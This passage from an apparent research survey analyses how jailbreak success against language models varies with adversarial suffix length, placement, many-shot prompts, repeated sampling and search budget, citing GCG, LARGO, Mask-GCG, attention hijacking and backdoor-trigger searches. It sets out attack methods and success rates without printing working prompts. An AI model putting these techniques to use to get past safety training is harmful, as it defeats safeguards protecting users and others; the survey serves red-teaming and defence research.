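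To compare tokens with activations, Fort replaced tokens at the start of a random 40-token context for Pythia-70M. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the best one and moved on to the next position. It took 11.7 input tokens to dictate one output token, 16.7 to dictate two and 33.4 to dictate four. Fort averages these to about eight input tokens per output token, while one token's activations had dictated 24 output tokens. Activations were therefore about 200 times as powerful as tokens, less than the predicted 525 times. Per bit, tokens did better, needing about 8 input bits per output bit while activations needed 22. Fort attributes this to the model having learned from tokens and never seen arbitrary vectors in training. The token search never went back to change an earlier position, so eight input tokens per output token is again an upper bound.

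Counting also shows that an attacker needs at least $t$ tokens to be able to force every possible output of $t$ tokens, whatever search method they use. If the rest of the input is fixed, $L$ tokens chosen freely from a vocabulary of size $V$ make at most $V^L$ different inputs, and a deterministic model turns these into at most $V^L$ different outputs. There are $V^t$ possible outputs of $t$ tokens, so $L$ must be at least $t$.

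Real attackers rarely want an arbitrary output, so neither this limit nor Fort's figure of eight input tokens per output token applies to them directly. For example, a short request to count to a thousand gets thousands of tokens from a model that follows instructions. At Fort's ratio, a 20-token suffix could control only two or three output tokens, yet GCG's suffixes of that length made Vicuna-7B produce whole strings of English. English is much more predictable than a random sequence, so it takes fewer bits to specify. GCG was also a better search method than Fort's and was run on a much larger model.

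### One chosen word with ten tokens

Bhargava and colleagues asked the narrower question of how often at most ten tokens can make a model produce one chosen next token. They borrowed terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system. An output is *reachable* with $k$ tokens if some text of at most $k$ tokens produces it. Each test case consists of a starting text and a target token, and $S(k)$ is the share of targets that are reachable with $k$ tokens.

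The starting texts were Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the optimized tokens went in front of them. For one, two and three tokens, the search was like Fort's, except that it built the prompt backwards from the passage. If that failed, the researchers ran GCG at lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens and stopped at the first success. A success at one length also counts at every longer length, so the measured curve cannot fall as length increases.

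Success depended heavily on how they chose the target:

| Target token | Models | Reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The word that really came next in Wikipedia | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B | 97.0–98.6% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely next tokens | Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B, Llama-7B | 85.5–89.4% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | Falcon-7B | 46.4% |

The last figure is surprisingly close to Fort's. Fort needed 11.7 tokens to force a random token half the time on Pythia-70M, and Bhargava and colleagues forced one 46 percent of the time with ten tokens on Falcon-7B. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Falcon-7B has a hundred times as many parameters and the searches differed.

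All these percentages are lower bounds on $S(10)$. The search didn't reach over half of the evenly drawn targets. Bhargava and colleagues write that these targets "were unreachable", but their experiment doesn't show that. Each GCG run had 34 rounds of 768 candidates, or about 26,000 evaluations, a tenth of the number in the standard 2023 run. Their simpler search generally beat GCG at lengths up to three tokens, so GCG missed short prompts that existed.

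By the bits argument, less likely targets should need longer prompts, but the evidence is mixed. The success rate drops from 97 to 46 percent as the targets become less likely. But among the evenly drawn targets that the search did reach, the required length was almost unrelated to how unlikely the target had been. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the model's least likely tokens its most likely.

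The share of targets that the search missed fell roughly exponentially as the limit rose toward ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues leave open whether this trend continues at greater lengths. These results don't directly concern jailbreaks, because eliciting a single next token is a much smaller goal than eliciting a long reply to a forbidden request.

### What the proofs cover

Apart from the counting limit, the token figures above are all measurements. Bhargava and colleagues also prove a lower bound on length, but for a single self-attention layer, the component of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens. Some of what the fixed tokens contribute may point away from the output the attacker wants, and the attacker's $k$ tokens have to cancel that part. If its size is $\|Y_{x,\perp}\|$,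 the attacker cannot succeed when

$$\|Y_{x,\perp}\| > k\gamma, \qquad \gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g}\,\sigma_v M_u.$$

Here $\sigma_v M_u$ caps the size of one attacker token's contribution, $e^{\alpha}$ caps the attention it can receive, and $g$ is the total attention on the fixed tokens. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so the condition excludes fewer outputs as the attacker's text gets longer.

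The bound is weak because $e^{\alpha}$ grows so fast. If $\alpha$ is 10 and $g$ is 1,000, $e^{\alpha}/g$ is about 22, and one attacker token can outweigh all the fixed tokens together. If attacker tokens and fixed tokens also have the same size limit, $\|Y_{x,\perp}\|$ can never exceed $\sigma_v M_u$, so the theorem excludes nothing even at $k = 1$. Under the same assumption, it never excludes anything once the attacker has as many tokens as the fixed text. Bhargava and colleagues call extending the theorem to many layers an open problem. A later survey, *When control meets large language models* (2026), still describes theoretical limits for self-attention alongside lower bounds from optimized prompts.

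*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for any model, because it relies only on sampling. Suppose one sorts replies into "toxic" and "not toxic" and draws inputs at random from a chosen distribution. After 368 draws, one can be 95 percent sure of having seen every type of reply with a probability of at least 1 percent. But an attacker can also use unlikely inputs. Covering replies as rare as the targets of Carlini and colleagues, at one in a million, would take about 3.7 million draws, and a working suffix could be far rarer than that.

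Other proofs show that attacks exist. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that many building blocks of modern models are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. The theorem doesn't give a number of tokens. The input it guarantees also may not correspond to any text, because the outputs of these components form a continuous space, which a discrete set of token strings cannot cover.

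Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, connect the existence of an attack to its length. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with small weight $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above), and a well-behaved one, with weight $1 - \alpha$. A prompt that sounds like the bad component shifts weight toward it, much as evidence shifts belief between two hypotheses. They prove that if the two components are different enough, then for any $\alpha$ above zero, some prompt makes the model behave like the bad component.

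Their definitions also allow a rough estimate of the length. Let $\beta$ be the minimum average evidence per sentence, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable the bad component makes it. Then some prompt of $n$ sentences multiplies the odds of the bad component by at least $e^{n\beta}$, and the two components are level when

$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the prompt needs about 7 sentences if $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and about 14 if $\alpha$ is one in a million. Safety training that made the bad component a thousand times rarer would therefore only double the prompt's length, if $\beta$ stayed the same. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training with human feedback raises $\beta$, which would shorten the prompt. The estimate is an upper bound on the length an attacker needs, and it holds only to the extent that a real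 model behaves like such a mixture.

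## How jailbreak success changes with suffix length

Several researchers have measured how often jailbreaks succeed at different suffix lengths, and their results look contradictory. In one experiment, success was highest at 25 tokens and lowest at 60. In another, it was still rising at 300 tokens. In a third, success was almost the same at 20 and 30 tokens. The experiments used different search methods, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

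### The measured curves

The peak at 25 tokens comes from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024). Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search to make the model more likely to begin its reply with "Sure", as Gao and colleagues later did with invisible characters. To choose a suffix length, Andriushchenko's team ran 1,000 iterations at each of several lengths on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

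In this attack, the 25 optimized tokens of the suffix made up less than a tenth of the attacker's text. They followed a handwritten prompt of more than 200 words, with instructions on how the model should begin its reply and which words it should avoid. The prompt alone worked on 20 percent of requests to Gemma-7B. Adding the suffix raised this to 84 percent in the main experiments, which allowed up to 10,000 iterations.

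Li, Wang and Mao (2025), in *LARGO*, tested much longer suffixes on Llama 2-7B, an open chat model from 2023 that is harder to jailbreak than most models of its time. LARGO first optimizes one input vector for each suffix token. It then prompts the model to summarize the vectors as if they were a message, and the summary, which is ordinary text of the same length, becomes the suffix. If the suffix fails, the attack converts it back into vectors and starts again, for up to 15 rounds. LARGO succeeded on 13.0 percent of 200 requests with 50-token suffixes and 65.0 percent with 300-token suffixes. Li and colleagues suggest that even longer suffixes might do better.

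*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing a plateau. It tested ordinary GCG with 20-token and 30-token suffixes on three open models, using 250 rounds and 50 requests. Average success was 77 percent at 20 tokens and 81 percent at 30. On Llama 2-13B, success rose from 74 to 80 percent, a difference of three requests, and the higher figure is within the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower one (61.8 to 86.2 percent). The two lengths are too close together to show where a plateau begins or ends.

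All three groups attacked Llama 2-7B, so their results for that model can go side by side:

| Optimized tokens | Attack on Llama 2-7B | Success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GCG (Mu and colleagues) | 58% | Keywords |
| 25 | Handwritten prompt and random search (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 50% | GPT-4 |
| 25 | The same, starting from a suffix that worked on an easier request | 100% | GPT-4 |
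| 30 | GCG (Mu and colleagues) | 64% | Keywords |
| 50 | LARGO (Li and colleagues) | 13.0% | Keywords |
| 100 | LARGO | 19.5% | Keywords |
| 200 | LARGO | 42.0% | Keywords |
| 200 | GCG, as run by Li and colleagues | 39.0% | Keywords |
| 300 | LARGO | 65.0% | Keywords |

Across methods, suffix length predicts very little about jailbreak success. GCG with 20 tokens did better than either LARGO or GCG with 200. The comparison between the two GCG lengths may be unfair to the longer suffix, because Li and colleagues gave GCG the same number of search iterations as LARGO, possibly far fewer than 250.

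Differences of a few points between these rows are not meaningful. In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models while switching a safety instruction, a reply template and several attacks on and off. They found that even small prompt changes could shift success rates by a statistically significant amount. The experiments in the table differ much more than that, including in their requests and judges.

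These curves also come from small, older open models, all from 2023 or early 2024 and none with more than 13 billion parameters. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) still optimized its suffixes on Llama 2, where suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best. The same paper reports 80 percent success in an ablation that apparently used 20-token suffixes, so 40 tokens may not be necessary on that model. These results are weak evidence about the much larger commercial models of 2026.

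### More capacity

Li and colleagues attribute their rising curve to capacity, since a longer suffix has more room for whatever patterns make the model comply. Capacity can explain a rising curve but not a falling one, because raising the length limit can't lower the best possible success rate.

A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Li and colleagues skipped the optimization and had the model turn random vectors into text. The resulting passages were also fluent, but they worked on only 2.0 percent of requests to Llama 2-7B, compared with 42.0 percent for optimized passages. A long irrelevant passage is therefore not enough to confuse the model into complying.

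But why does LARGO need hundreds of tokens when GCG does well with 20? One reason is that LARGO writes ordinary text, in which each token is fairly predictable and so leaves less to choose. At 50 tokens, its suffixes had a perplexity of 69, which means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 69 equally likely ones. That is $\log_2 69 \approx 6.1$ bits per token. GCG chooses freely from Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token. In total:

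$$50 \times 6.1 \approx 305 \text{ bits}, \qquad 20 \times 15 = 300 \text{ bits}.$$

By this rough measure, the shortest suffixes in LARGO's curve have about as much capacity as an ordinary GCG suffix, so the curve begins roughly where GCG's usual length is. (The measure is rough partly because a different model, GPT-2, computed the perplexity.)

Capacity still doesn't explain the whole gap, since GCG succeeded in 58 percent of cases with its 300 bits and LARGO in 13 percent. LARGO optimizes vectors and relies on the model to put them into words, which probably loses much of what made the vectors effective.

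### A harder search

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that longer suffixes produced a lower average probability of "Sure", even though the search had more tokens to adjust. They attribute this to the difficulty of the optimization. A search of 1,000 iterations has 40 iterations per token for a 25-token suffix but only about 17 for a 60-token suffix, and both are very small budgets by GCG's standards.

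A better search raises success without any extra tokens, as expected if the search is the obstacle. Andriushchenko and colleagues started the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. With the same initial length of 25 tokens, success rose from 84 to 100 percent on Gemma-7B and from 50 to 100 percent on Llama 2-7B. Of the length increases measured for GCG and LARGO, only LARGO's increase from 50 to 300 tokens raised success by as much.

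The same paper also provides evidence from a competition to find secret triggers. The organizers had trained five versions of Llama 2-7B to drop their refusals whenever a trigger of 5 to 15 tokens followed the request. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who won, first narrowed the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to a few dozen candidates for most of the models. They then searched only for five-token triggers because that length gave the best results.

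Even with a pool of 50 candidate tokens, there are about 300 million five-token triggers and $3 \times 10^{25}$ fifteen-token ones. The triggers found by the search scored a total of −30.22 on the competition's scale, where lower is better, while the true triggers scored −37.48. Better triggers therefore existed, some possibly longer, but searches at longer lengths didn't find them.

If the peak at 25 tokens comes from a shortage of iterations, it should move to longer suffixes when the search runs for longer. The published curve doesn't test this, because Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted success against length only for runs of 1,000 iterations.

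It could also explain why LARGO's curve has no peak up to 300 tokens. Random search and GCG both spread their changes more thinly over a longer suffix. LARGO adjusts every vector at each gradient step, so a longer suffix doesn't reduce the number of updates each vector gets. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and their shortest suffix had 50 tokens, so their curve hardly overlaps with the one for Gemma-7B.

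### Replies that go off topic

Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw very long suffixes, such as those of 60 tokens, lead the model to answer an unrelated request. The search succeeded in making the reply begin with "Sure", but the judge didn't rate the rest as harmful.

Their data partly support this. The 60-token runs had the lowest success rate, but at least one other length had a lower average probability of "Sure". A harder search would explain a low probability of "Sure", but not why 60 tokens succeeded less often than a length at which the search had gone less well.

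LARGO's suffixes also affect the topic of the model's reply. In one example from Li and colleagues, the request is for instructions on robbing a bank and the suffix is a message about a delayed delivery. The model offers instructions "based on the messages you provided" and starts by recommending patience. In another, a reply about insider trading includes Alex and Jack, two characters from the suffix.

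Such replies can pass the judge used for LARGO's curve, which checks that the reply has no stock refusal and contains keywords from the request. Li and colleagues also used StrongREJECT, a stricter method in which GPT-4 grades how specific and convincing a reply is. With StrongREJECT, LARGO's measured success rate at 200 tokens fell from 42 to 28 percent. They didn't report StrongREJECT results for the other lengths.

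The rise from 50 to 200 tokens is probably real, because the 28 percent success rate at 200 tokens under the strict judge is still more than double the 13 percent at 50 tokens under the lenient one. The rise from 200 to 300 is less certain, because it would disappear if the strict judge rejected 57 percent of the successes at 300 tokens, compared with 33 percent at 200. That would be a large change, but longer suffixes might well produce more off-topic replies.

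### Lengths that transfer

The best suffix length also depends on which model the attacker wants to break. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred significantly better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

The paper suggests that long suffixes overfit, exploiting quirks of the model they were built on, while short ones act as more general triggers. If this is right, a longer suffix helps a white-box attacker but hurts one who has to rely on transfer. Success rates measured at different lengths on an open model could then lead an attacker to choose the wrong length for a closed model.

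### How many of the tokens matter

Mu and colleagues asked whether GCG's suffixes contain tokens that don't help the attack. Their method, Mask-GCG, gives each token a number between 0 and 1 that scales the token's input vector. During the search, a penalty pushes these numbers down, and the attack loss pushes them back up for tokens that help. Mask-GCG deletes a token when its number falls below a threshold, but restores it if the deletion makes the loss worse.

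Few tokens were removable. Averaged over the three models, Mask-GCG deleted 4.1 percent of a 20-token suffix, or less than one token, and 7.5 percent of a 30-token suffix, or about two. At most, it cut 30 tokens to 18. The average success rate stayed at 77 percent for 20-token suffixes and went from 81 to 78 percent for 30-token ones, a drop within the margin of error. Mask-GCG tended to assign low numbers to punctuation and function words and higher numbers to words with more meaning.

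GCG fits each token in a suffix to all the others, so deleting one damages that particular suffix. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a jailbreak needs about 19 tokens, because a suffix optimized at a shorter length might also work.

Mask-GCG deleted only about 1.4 more tokens from the 30-token suffixes than from the 20-token ones, so most of the ten additional tokens apparently had some effect. Yet average success was just four points higher. The search seems to use whatever tokens are available, whether or not the attack needs them.

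*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training a model against suffixes of only 20 or 30 tokens can make it strongly robust to longer ones, which also suggests that short and long suffixes have something in common.

### What a suffix does inside the model

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, used GCG's default settings to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, each optimized for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Although the settings were the same, the suffixes' success rates varied widely. Most worked on at least 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60 percent.

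Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention, the only way information moves between tokens, from the suffix to various later parts of the sequence. The attacks almost always failed when they blocked it between the suffix and the last chat-template tokens, which come just before the reply, but only occasionally when they blocked it between the suffix and the start of the reply.

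They also tried the reverse, replacing the attention output at those template tokens in a failed prompt with the output from a successful attack on the same request. The failed prompt then worked in most of the 300 pairs they tested. A GCG suffix therefore works mostly by changing the attention output at a handful of template tokens, which may partly explain why a short suffix can be enough.

To measure how strongly a suffix affects the last template token, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output there into contributions from different parts of the input. If $Y$ is the total output and $Y_T$ is the part that comes from the tokens in $T$, the dominance of $T$ is

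$$D_T = \frac{\langle Y_T, Y \rangle}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak, while the request contributed almost nothing in many layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Suffixes that hijacked more strongly also tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the relationship was clearest.

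Two further experiments suggest that this is more than a correlation. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's objective to reward attention to the suffix, the average suffix worked on more requests, with no additional computation:

| Model | Ordinary GCG | GCG with the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

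They then did the opposite, weakening the strongest 1 percent of the connections between the user's input and the template tokens to a tenth of their strength. The success rate on a set of prompts fell from 60 percent to between 9 and 24 percent, depending on the model. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

Hijacking might also explain why long suffixes pull replies off topic. Dominance is a sum over tokens, so a longer suffix has more terms and could outweigh the request. If the request has too little influence, the model may answer something else. This is speculation, because Ben-Tov and colleagues compared suffixes made with the same settings and didn't examine how dominance changes with length in their main experiments.

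### Before or after the request

Nearly all of this work puts the optimized tokens after the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested whether that is the best place. The researchers ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against five open models, once with the tokens after the request and once before it, and used GPT-4 to judge the replies. They also moved each optimized string to the other position and recorded how often it worked in at least one position.

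| Model | Prefix | Suffix | Made as a prefix, tried in both positions | Made as a suffix, tried in both positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 61% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 2-7B | 35% | 40% | 36% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% | 99% | 97% |

Suffixes succeeded slightly more often on average, 56 percent of the time compared with 52 for prefixes, but prefixes had a clear advantage on Qwen2.5-7B. On Vicuna-7B, 17 of the strings made as prefixes failed in front of the request, but 16 of those worked when Eddoubi and colleagues moved them to the end.

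Moving the tokens sometimes had an even larger effect when the attack had to transfer to another model. Suffixes made on Llama 2-7B worked on Vicuna-7B 24 percent of the time in their original position and 73 percent of the time when success in either position counted. Some of this gain could come from having two attempts instead of one, but position can still matter as much as ten extra tokens.

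Ben-Tov and colleagues' account of hijacking covers suffixes, and prefixes may work differently. When a successful attack on Llama 2-7B used a prefix, attention to the request was higher than attention to the optimized tokens in most layers. This doesn't contradict Ben-Tov and colleagues' findings, because they measured contributions to the last template token, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention from the target reply.

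### Additions of a few ordinary tokens

*Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack with the shortest additions in this literature. Unlike GCG, the attack counts any reply that carries out the request as a success, whatever the wording, and it never uses gibberish.

The search starts with the request and no suffix. At each step it extends every candidate suffix by one token, using only tokens that are fairly likely to come next according to the target model. If the threshold is a probability of 1 in 20, at most 20 tokens can qualify for each candidate. Another model, trained to recognize harmful replies, checks whether any candidate has worked, and the search stops at the first success. Because the search tries all one-token suffixes before any two-token suffixes, and so on, it tends to find short suffixes.

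In the main experiments, Lian and colleagues limited the search to 25,000 nodes, or candidate additions, per request. With 20 choices at each step, there are 8,420 additions of up to three tokens and 168,420 of up to four. The budget would run out before the search covered all the four-token additions, although the search could go deeper where fewer tokens passed the threshold. Lian and colleagues describe the successful prompts as "remarkably concise".

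The attack succeeded on an average of 89.4 percent of requests across 18 open models, and on every request for 11 of them, including a small DeepSeek R1 model from 2025. GCG averaged 69.8 percent on the same models.

However, a count of two or three tokens doesn't reflect how little resistance many of these models had to begin with. When Lian and colleagues sent the harmful requests with nothing added, 43.4 percent succeeded on average, and 84.5 percent succeeded on Zephyr-7B, a model without safety training. On such models the success rate is already high at zero tokens, so adding a few can raise it only a little.

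The count also omits the thousands of additions the search may try and discard, and the search's other requirements. The attacker has to see the target's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal, and run a 13-billion-parameter judge.

However, picking one of 25,000 candidates takes only $\log_2 25{,}000 \approx 14.6$ bits, about as many as picking one token from a vocabulary of 32,000. That was enough for every request to succeed on 11 models. Picking a 20-token GCG suffix takes about 20 times as many bits.

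The attack was often not enough for models with stronger safety training. On Llama 2-7B, it raised success from 1.5 percent with nothing added to 30.3 percent, while GCG reached 46.3 percent. On Llama 3.1-8B, it reached 45.0 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for GCG. Lian and colleagues report that its success on this model passed 80 percent when they allowed more attempts. They don't know how much higher it could go, because continuing the search required too much computation.

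## Longer prompts, repeated attempts and more computation

An attacker who can't find a short suffix that works can write a longer prompt, try the same request many times, or put more computation into the search. Some of the strongest published jailbreaks combine these, so their suffix length reflects only a small part of the resources they used.

### Long readable prompts

Human-written jailbreaks are usually much longer than GCG's suffixes. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024; later renamed *JailbreakRadar*) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 forbidden questions. The questions alone averaged about 15 tokens. Three popular prompts from a public website averaged 677 tokens, and the shortest of them, AIM, averaged 383. Such prompts tend to give the model a role to play, repeat their purpose and specify the format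 of the answer, which makes them longer.

Four methods that start from handwritten prompts and alter them also averaged more than 300 tokens each. One of these, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, combines a handwritten prompt with a short suffix.

GCG had some of the shortest prompts among the methods that revise a prompt in response to feedback. With the usual 20-token suffix, a GCG prompt would be about 35 tokens long. GCG's prompts weren't the shortest overall, and some attackers produced very short prompts without optimizing any tokens. Translating the question into Zulu, for example, produced prompts of 38 tokens.

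Length alone was a poor guide to success:

| Prompt | Average tokens | Vicuna-7B | Llama 3-8B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 15 | 52% | 39% | 38% |
| The question in Zulu | 38 | 18% | 14% | 76% |
| AIM | 383 | 99% | 0% | 62% |

The rates in the first row are high because models readily answer some of the questions, such as those about political campaigning. On Llama 3, adding AIM's several hundred tokens made the attack less effective than sending the question alone. AIM was public and popular, so Llama 3's developers may have trained the model to refuse anything that resembled it. Chu and colleagues found that even lightweight defense models could stop attacks built from handwritten prompts, because these attacks share recognizable patterns.

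Commercial services charge by the token, which Chu and colleagues give as a reason for attackers to keep prompts short. But finding a short suffix is itself expensive. A standard GCG run evaluates 256,000 candidates, and at 35 tokens each that comes to about 9 million tokens. A 35-token prompt saves 642 tokens compared with a 677-token one, so the attacker would have to reuse the suffix on about 14,000 requests before the search paid for itself. (This counts every token equally and ignores the work of the people who wrote the long prompt.)

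The running times show a similar difference. GCG took an average of 2,162 minutes to attack all 160 questions, compared with 513 for Andriushchenko and colleagues' long-prompt attack. On the five open models, GCG succeeded 57 percent of the time and the long-prompt attack 85 percent. Chu and colleagues warn that the times are rough because many of the methods call outside services. All the models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

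### Many-shot jailbreaking

In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a very long prompt with example exchanges, called shots, in which a user asks for something forbidden and an assistant provides it. The attacker puts the real request at the end, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, who described the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), used up to hundreds of shots. They found that its effectiveness follows a power law. If $n$ is the number of shots, the negative log-probability of the harmful reply falls roughly as

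$$C n^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model and the task. This is the same kind of quantity that GCG minimizes, but the attacker lowers it by adding examples instead of searching for tokens.

To see what such a law implies, suppose $C = 16$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ (values chosen only for illustration), and that each shot takes 100 tokens:

| Shots | Prompt length in tokens | Negative log-probability | Probability of the harmful reply |
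|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,600 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 6,400 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 25,600 | 1 | 36.8% |

Each fourfold increase in length halves the negative log-probability. Safety training that doubled $C$ would force the attacker to use four times as many shots, but it wouldn't stop the attack if those shots fit in the context window. Anil and colleagues found roughly this pattern with ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the curve without making it less steep. Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better, and in one test reduced the success rate from 61 to 2 percent. These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier.

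### Sampling again

A model usually picks each token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An attacker can therefore repeat a prompt instead of writing a longer one.

Generation Exploitation, one of the methods Chu and colleagues tested, leaves the question unchanged and collects 50 replies under different sampling settings. The attack counts as a success if any reply is harmful. On the five open models it succeeded 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for GCG and 40 percent for a single reply to the plain question. Some of the gain may come from the unusual settings rather than the number of attempts.

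Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changes the prompt slightly on each attempt, for instance by shuffling letters or switching capitals. The request stays recognizable, and each change gives the attacker another chance even when a service always returns the most probable reply to a given prompt.

How quickly repeated attempts pay off depends on how safe the model is on the hardest requests. For a given request, let $P$ be the probability that one attempt fails. If attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $P^k$. Since $P$ differs between requests, the share of requests that survive $k$ attempts is the average

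$$F(k) = E[P^k].$$

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, analyze how this average behaves. After many attempts, nearly all the surviving requests are ones with $P$ close to 1, so the shape of the curve depends on how common those are. Suppose the share of requests with $P$ above $1 - \varepsilon$ is about $c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$ for small $\varepsilon$. The requests likely to survive $k$ attempts are those with a success chance below about $1/k$, and their share is proportional to $(1/k)^{\nu}$. The exact calculation gives

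$$F(k) \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu + 1)\,k^{-\nu},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, so the failure rate falls as a power of $k$. If instead no request has a $P$ above some limit $p_{\max} < 1$, then $F(k) \le p_{\max}^k$, and the failure rate falls at least exponentially.

The table compares two imaginary models that both refuse half of requests on the first attempt. The first follows one of Halder and colleagues' formulas with $\nu = 1/2$, so about 6 percent of requests have less than a 1 percent chance of success per attempt. With the second model, every request has a 50 percent chance of success per attempt.

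| Attempts | Failure rate, some requests almost perfectly safe | Failure rate, all requests equally safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 5.6% | less than $10^{-28}$% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | practically zero |

For the first model, halving the failure rate takes four times as many attempts. For the second, it takes one more attempt. A success rate measured with a single attempt can't distinguish them. (If 5 percent of requests were completely safe, with $P = 1$, the failure rate would level off at 5 percent.)

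Mixed cases are possible too. If $P$ is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, then $F(k) = 0.9^k/(k+1)$, which combines a power of $k$ with an exponential. The failure rate is 45 percent after one attempt, 3.2 percent after ten, and about 0.00003 percent after a hundred. Halder and colleagues fit their experiments with a formula of this kind, which for small failure rates becomes

$$F(k) \approx C k^{-\nu} e^{-\mu k}.$$

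A $\mu$ of zero gives a pure power law, and a positive $\mu$ makes the curve eventually exponential.

### Whether a longer suffix changes the curve

Halder and colleagues argue that an adversarial suffix can change the curve from a power law to an exponential. They call the attack "prompt injection", but the attacker is the user, so it is a jailbreak.

Their theory represents a language model as a spin glass, a physics model of many small magnets with random interactions. Each magnet stands for a token and can point up or down, and some clusters of arrangements count as unsafe. The suffix acts as a magnetic field that pulls the system toward those clusters.

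A weak field multiplies the odds of an unsafe reply by a constant factor $e^{\lambda}$. This makes every request easier, but a request that was almost perfectly safe stays almost perfectly safe. After many attempts,

$$F(k) \approx C\,(k e^{\lambda})^{-\nu}.$$

The factor $e^{\lambda}$ multiplies $k$, so as long as this approximation holds, a suffix that doubles the odds on every request has the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. The suffix does not change the exponent $\nu$.

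According to the theory, a strong field pulls nearly every reply into the unsafe region, so no request remains almost perfectly safe and the failure rate should fall exponentially. But the theorem for this case proves only that the failure rate falls *no faster* than an exponential, which is also true of a power law. In fact, $E[P^k]$ is never smaller than $(E[P])^k$, whatever the distribution of $P$. The support for exponential decline comes from simulations with 24 magnets and from experiments on language models, and Halder and colleagues leave a fuller analysis to future work.

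The experiments used 520 harmful requests, with up to 125 or 128 replies to each, depending on the version of the paper. Without a suffix, success grew slowly as the number of replies increased, in line with a power law. Adding a suffix made the failure rate on several Llama models fall much faster.

Halder and colleagues write that short added prompts correspond to a weak field and long ones to a strong field, but there is little evidence that length itself makes the difference. An earlier version of the paper compared 0, 14 and 20 added tokens on two small Llama models, and the estimates of both $\nu$ and $\mu$ tended to rise with the number of tokens. But the 14 tokens were the first 14 of the 20. GCG chooses its tokens to work together, so cutting off the last six probably weakens the suffix more than the shorter length alone would. A fair test would have optimized a new 14-token suffix.

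The current version compares prompts without a suffix to attacks using GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by mutating and recombining them. The attack method therefore varies along with the length. Neither version tests suffixes optimized separately at several lengths, so the link between length and field strength is mostly assumed.

With a GCG suffix, Vicuna-7B showed the fast decline, but a commercial model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-4.5 Turbo still followed a power law. They suggest this is because the stronger model reasons better and is less susceptible. A simpler explanation is that they built the suffix on Vicuna, so it was a white-box attack on Vicuna but only a transferred attack on the commercial model.

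Errors by the judge are another concern, because they accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrongly accepted 1 percent of failed replies. After 125 attempts at a perfectly safe request, the chance of at least one false success would be

$$1 - 0.99^{125} \approx 72\%.$$

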